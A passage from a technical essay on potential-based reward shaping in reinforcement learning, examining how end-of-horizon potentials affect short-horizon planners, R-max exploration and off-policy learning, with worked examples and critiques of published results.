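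The 2013 paper states more simply that optimising the shaped reward also optimises the original one. This cannot be true for a short horizon, because if both rewards always had the same best plans, shaping would not have changed the results of the paper's own experiment.

### Leaving before the work is done

That experiment used RockSample, a standard test problem. The agent moves around a grid with rocks of unknown quality and can check them with a sensor. It earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one and earns 10 for leaving the grid. An agent with a short horizon tends to leave too early, because the reward for leaving is certain and close while the good rocks are beyond its horizon.

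Eck and colleagues compared planning without shaping to planning with each of three potentials. One measured how certain the agent was about the rocks, and another measured how close it was to a rock it was uncertain about. The third, NoExit, favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving. With any of the three, the agent earned more of the original reward than without shaping at the shortest horizons, and it did not earn significantly less at any horizon. NoExit did much better than planning without shaping because it corrected the mistake that a short horizon causes.

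An example with the same rewards shows how large such a potential has to be. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the agent can either leave on the first step or sample a good rock on step 6 and leave on step 12. The longer route is worth 7.74 + 5.69 = 13.43, compared with 10 for leaving at once. A planner that looks three steps ahead counts the longer route as 0, so it will prefer that route only if the state it reaches after three steps has a potential above 10/0.95³, or about 11.7. The true value of that state is 15.7, so using V\* as the potential would be enough.

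The same potential can also keep the agent in the grid forever. Suppose it stays at 12 after the agent has sampled every good rock. Wandering for three steps then scores 0.857 × 12 = 10.3, which is more than the 10 for leaving. The agent takes one step, plans again and finds another potential of 12 three steps ahead. It always replans before reaching the end of a plan, so it keeps wandering for a reward it never receives. The potential therefore has to fall once the good rocks have been sampled, which is possible if it depends on the rocks that remain.

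### Rewarding certainty in a larger search

*Information Particle Filter Tree* (Fischer and Taş, 2020) extends this approach to tasks with continuous states and observations. Its planner samples possible futures instead of working through all of them. It represents a belief by a small set of possible states, 20 in most of the tests. The potential is the belief's negative entropy, which measures certainty. This is a reasonable substitute for V\* because an agent that knows more can choose better, and it doesn't require the designer to know where the rewards are.

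One test, Light Dark, requires the agent to stop at a target point on a line. The reward is 100 for stopping there, −100 for stopping anywhere else and −1 for each move. The agent's position readings are accurate only near a light 10 units from the target, so it may have to move away from the target to locate itself. In another test, Laser Tag, the agent has to find and catch a moving target among obstacles.

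The table gives the average original reward over 1,000 simulations, with one second of planning per step. "No shaping" is the planner that Fischer and Taş built on. "Discounted" uses γΦ(b′) − Φ(b) for a step from belief b to b′, and "undiscounted" leaves out γ.

| Task | No shaping | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark, moves of 1 or 10 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 58.2 |
| Light Dark, moves of 1 or 3 | 33.9 | 27.8 | 34.8 |
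| Continuous Light Dark, moves of 1 or 10 | −33.1 | 38.4 | 35.7 |
| Continuous Light Dark, moves of 1 or 3 | −19.6 | 32.3 | 35.9 |
| Laser Tag | −12.0 | −8.9 | −9.0 |

On the two continuous tasks, planning failed without shaping and succeeded with it. Shaping was hardly needed on the simpler tasks, where true potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping. The loss of 6.1 in the second row is far larger than the standard errors of 0.8. Shaping is not the only difference between the columns, because the new planner also draws fresh samples for each simulated future. However, Fischer and Taş report that the new planner's performance approaches that of the older one as the weight of the shaping rewards goes to 0.

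The method's drawback is that this weight has to be tuned. On the last Light Dark task, the undiscounted form performed about equally well for weights from 60 to 120, but did worse at higher weights because the agent spent too much effort gathering information. Fischer and Taş justify the discounted form by its policy invariance over an infinite horizon. But if that invariance also held at a limited depth, the weight would not affect an exact planner's choices.

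### What a leaf score cannot repair

Grześ extends the zero rule to UCT, a planning algorithm that samples paths from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. Setting the potential to zero wherever a path reaches the depth limit would cancel the benefit of shaping, because it is the same as removing the leaf scores. Grześ acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that shaping a planner requires non-zero end potentials. The zero rule still applies when a simulated path reaches a real terminal state, because no later reward is cut off there.

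Sorg and colleagues also show that leaf scores cannot correct every planning error. A planner that samples only a few outcomes of each action gets noisy estimates, and because it picks the highest one, it tends to overestimate its return. UCT also includes the returns from its early, badly chosen actions in its averages. These errors arise throughout the tree, so even using V\* at the leaves does not remove them.

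More general rewards can help here because they can depend on the path. Consider two paths from s₁ to s₃, one through s₂ and one through s₄. Any potential adds γ²Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₁) to both, but a general reward can favour one of them. In experiments by Sorg and colleagues, rewards optimised for a particular planner outperformed leaf scores when the planner made such errors. However, these rewards have to be tuned to the planner, and a longer horizon is not guaranteed to restore the original best policy.

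### Unknown states in R-max

A planner can also reach a part of the task that its model doesn't cover before it reaches its horizon. R-max is a learning algorithm that builds a model of the task from experience and plans with it. Until the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, R-max marks the result as *unknown* and values it at V_max, the highest return possible in the task. The agent therefore either follows a plan that is good according to its current model or heads for an unknown result and learns from it. Proofs rely on this optimism to show that R-max finds a nearly optimal policy after a limited amount of experience.

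In the planner's calculations, a path ends at the first unknown state, s_N. Its score is

Σ γ^i R(s_i) + γ^N V_max,

where the sum covers the known steps before s_N. Shaping adds γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), as it does for an episode that really ends there.

Suppose rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.9, so V_max is 10. A junction with potential 0 has one unknown state two steps to its left and another three steps to its right, with no rewards on the way to either.

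| Potentials of the unknown states | Score of left | Score of right | Explored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both | 8.1 | 7.29 | Left |
| 0 on the left, 2 on the right | 8.1 | 0.729 × 12 = 8.75 | Right |

Without shaping, the agent goes to the nearer unknown state. A potential can send it to the more promising one, but only if the program keeps the potential at unknown states. Grześ points out that if unknown states have a potential of 0, even a very informative potential has no effect on R-max, because the potentials of known states cancel.

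The influence also ends by itself, because once the agent knows a state, paths no longer stop there, so its potential cancels like any other. If real terminal states have a potential of 0, shaping no longer biases the choice among plans that stay within the known part of the task.

### How optimistic the potential has to be

Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced shaping for algorithms of this kind. According to Grześ, they required the potential to be *admissible*, which means

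Φ(s) ≥ V\*(s) in every state.

Grześ traces this condition to an error in their derivation, a term γ^N V_max that they mistakenly added to the final expression for the shaped return. The unshaped score already contains V_max. In the corrected expression, shaping contributes only γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), so a potential of 0 or more in an unknown state cannot lower a path's score relative to the zero rule. Grześ concludes that shaping preserves optimism under three conditions:

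- unknown states have a potential of 0 or more
- known terminal states have a potential of 0
- all other states may have any potential.

A negative potential can stop the agent from exploring. If the unknown state on the left had a potential of −6, its score would be 0.81 × (10 − 6) = 3.24. An agent that already knew a plan worth 5 would never go there, even though the left route might be worth as much as 8.1.

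This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The planner in effect values an unknown state at V_max + Φ(s), which is optimistic as long as it is at least V\*(s). A slightly negative potential is therefore safe if V_max is far enough above V\*(s), but a designer rarely knows V\* well enough to rely on this.

The weaker condition matters because admissible potentials are hard to obtain. In *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Grzes and Kudenko (2009) learned the potential while the agent was learning the task. A potential learned this way may fall below V\*, but it is easy to keep it from going below 0.

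An admissible potential can directly reduce exploration if the program uses it *instead of* V_max. Suppose the designer knows that the state on the left can be worth at most 3. If the program assumes a value of 3, the left route scores 2.43, so an agent with a known plan worth 5 can safely ignore that route. If the program adds the 3 to V_max, the route scores 10.5 and the agent explores it. Added potentials can reduce exploration only by leading the agent sooner to a good plan that makes other unknown states not worth visiting. Grześ tests neither version experimentally, so the proof is the only support for the weaker condition.

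### One learner explores, another learns the task

The third use of end potentials is in learning without a model. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) argues that the zero rule can remove too much. If the only reward is at the goal, every episode that fails to reach it has a shaped return of −Φ(s₀). An agent that ends one room away from the goal gets the same return as one that never leaves the start, so the returns do not show which attempt was better.

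They therefore keep the end potential and use two learners:

1. The biased learner chooses the agent's actions and learns from the shaped rewards, including the end-state term.
2. The second learner never acts. It learns from the same steps, but with the task's own rewards.
3. When training ends, the program keeps the second learner's policy.

This requires an *off-policy* algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn the best policy from another policy's actions. Under the paper's definition, an off-policy algorithm converges to the optimal policy for any exploration policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state. The biased learner meets this condition because it sometimes acts at random. The second learner therefore converges however misleading the potential is, though a bad potential can make this much slower.

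The potential comes from a simplified version of the task, in which each state is a whole room. Cipollone and colleagues also limit how much worse the biased learner's best policy can be in the real task. The limit is

2n(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of simplified states, ν measures how much the real values vary where the agent enters a room, and ε how differently the biased and truly optimal policies move between rooms. In their eight-room grid, with γ = 0.98, this is 40,000 × (ε + γν). Values in the grid never exceed 1, so the limit is informative only if ε + γν is below 0.000025. It explains what makes a simplification useful but gives no practical assurance here.

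### The eight-room comparison

In the main test, the agent had to cross the eight rooms within 70 steps, and 4% of its moves failed and became random. Ordinary Q-learning did not converge within the experiment's 300,000 steps. The two-learner method converged, and did so faster than Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm with a proven limit on how long it takes. Each curve averaged ten runs, and the comparison included the steps spent solving the simplified task.

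They then did another ten two-learner runs, changing only the potential at the end of each episode, which they set to 0. The second learner improved noticeably faster when the program kept the end potential. Early in training, returns varied with the estimated distance to the goal only in the runs that kept it.

Their explanation is only partly right, because equal totals do not mean equal rewards on each step. Take two failed episodes in the corridor, each starting in cell 1 and lasting three steps, with γ = 0.9 and the usual potentials:

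| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right three times, end potential zeroed | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Right three times, end potential kept | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Left three times, either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last rows are equivalent for a learner that uses only the returns of complete episodes. But Q-learning updates its estimates after every step. Its first step to the right earns 0.18, so going right in cell 1 immediately has a higher estimated value than going left, whatever happens at the end.

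With the zero rule, this hint is temporary. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that the learner behaves as if its Q-values had started at Φ, and if it finds no reward, further updates gradually shrink these values. Cipollone and colleagues claim that the zero rule provides no *persistent* exploration bias, which leaves room for a temporary one. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) supports this distinction. It analyses agents that usually take the action they think best and otherwise act at random. Shaping with potentials of 0 at the start and the end does not change how efficiently this exploration finds better policies. The paper attributes the benefits seen in practice to the starting values.

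### What the end potential changed

Timeouts also complicate the comparison. The value of the goal is 0 in the simplified task, so the goal had a potential of 0 in both versions. The versions differed only in episodes that ran out of time, and the meaning of that difference depends on how the learners treat a timeout. The published pseudocode does not show this, because it gives the learners no signal that an episode has ended.

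If the learner treats a timeout as the end of the task, the kept potential is a lasting reward for finishing in a promising room, which is the persistent signal Cipollone and colleagues wanted. For an agent that always runs out of time after 70 steps, the formula for evenly spread cut-offs gives the potential a weight of about 0.41 in every estimate.

If the learner instead bootstraps at the timeout, its targets are correct only if the non-zero end potential is kept. Keeping it would also perform better in this case, but that result would not support the argument about returns.

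The experiment shows that keeping the potential at timeouts helped in this grid, but not why. Running both versions with and without bootstrapping at the timeout would distinguish between the two explanations.

It is also unclear how much the second learner contributes, since Canonaco and colleagues got better results in an eight-room grid without one. The second learner is meant to guard against a misleading potential. Cipollone and colleagues tested worse potentials by adding connections to the simplified map that did not exist in the real one. Learning slowed, but the agent still found the desired policy.

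In a harder task, a simulated robot had to visit two rooms in order and interact with anyone inside. Over five runs, neural-network agents learned faster with shaping than without. But the published curve shows only the biased learner's policy. The experiment is evidence that the biased rewards help with exploration, but it does not show whether a second network can learn the task well from data it did not collect.

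### Never paying the reward back

*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) relaxes policy invariance differently. Its method does not require the added rewards to cancel, and preserves only where the best policy eventually takes the agent, not the route. *Learning to Execute* (2021) uses this method to make a robot follow a rough plan. The task's reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The robot gets up to 0.5 extra for staying close to the plan and advancing along it, but no added reward at the goal.

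The guarantee holds only if the discount factor is high enough. Suppose the robot can stay at the goal and receive 1 on every step. If it needs k steps to get there and earns nothing on the way, going to the goal is worth γ^k/(1 − γ). Staying elsewhere is worth at most 0.5/(1 − γ), so the goal is better whenever γ^k is above 0.5. That is true for routes of up to 68 steps with γ = 0.99, and up to 692 steps with γ = 0.999.

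The calculation depends on the robot continuing to receive reward at the goal. If the episode ended there, the robot would receive its reward of 1 only once, while waiting forever at a place that gives a reward of 0.5 per step would be worth 50 with γ = 0.99.
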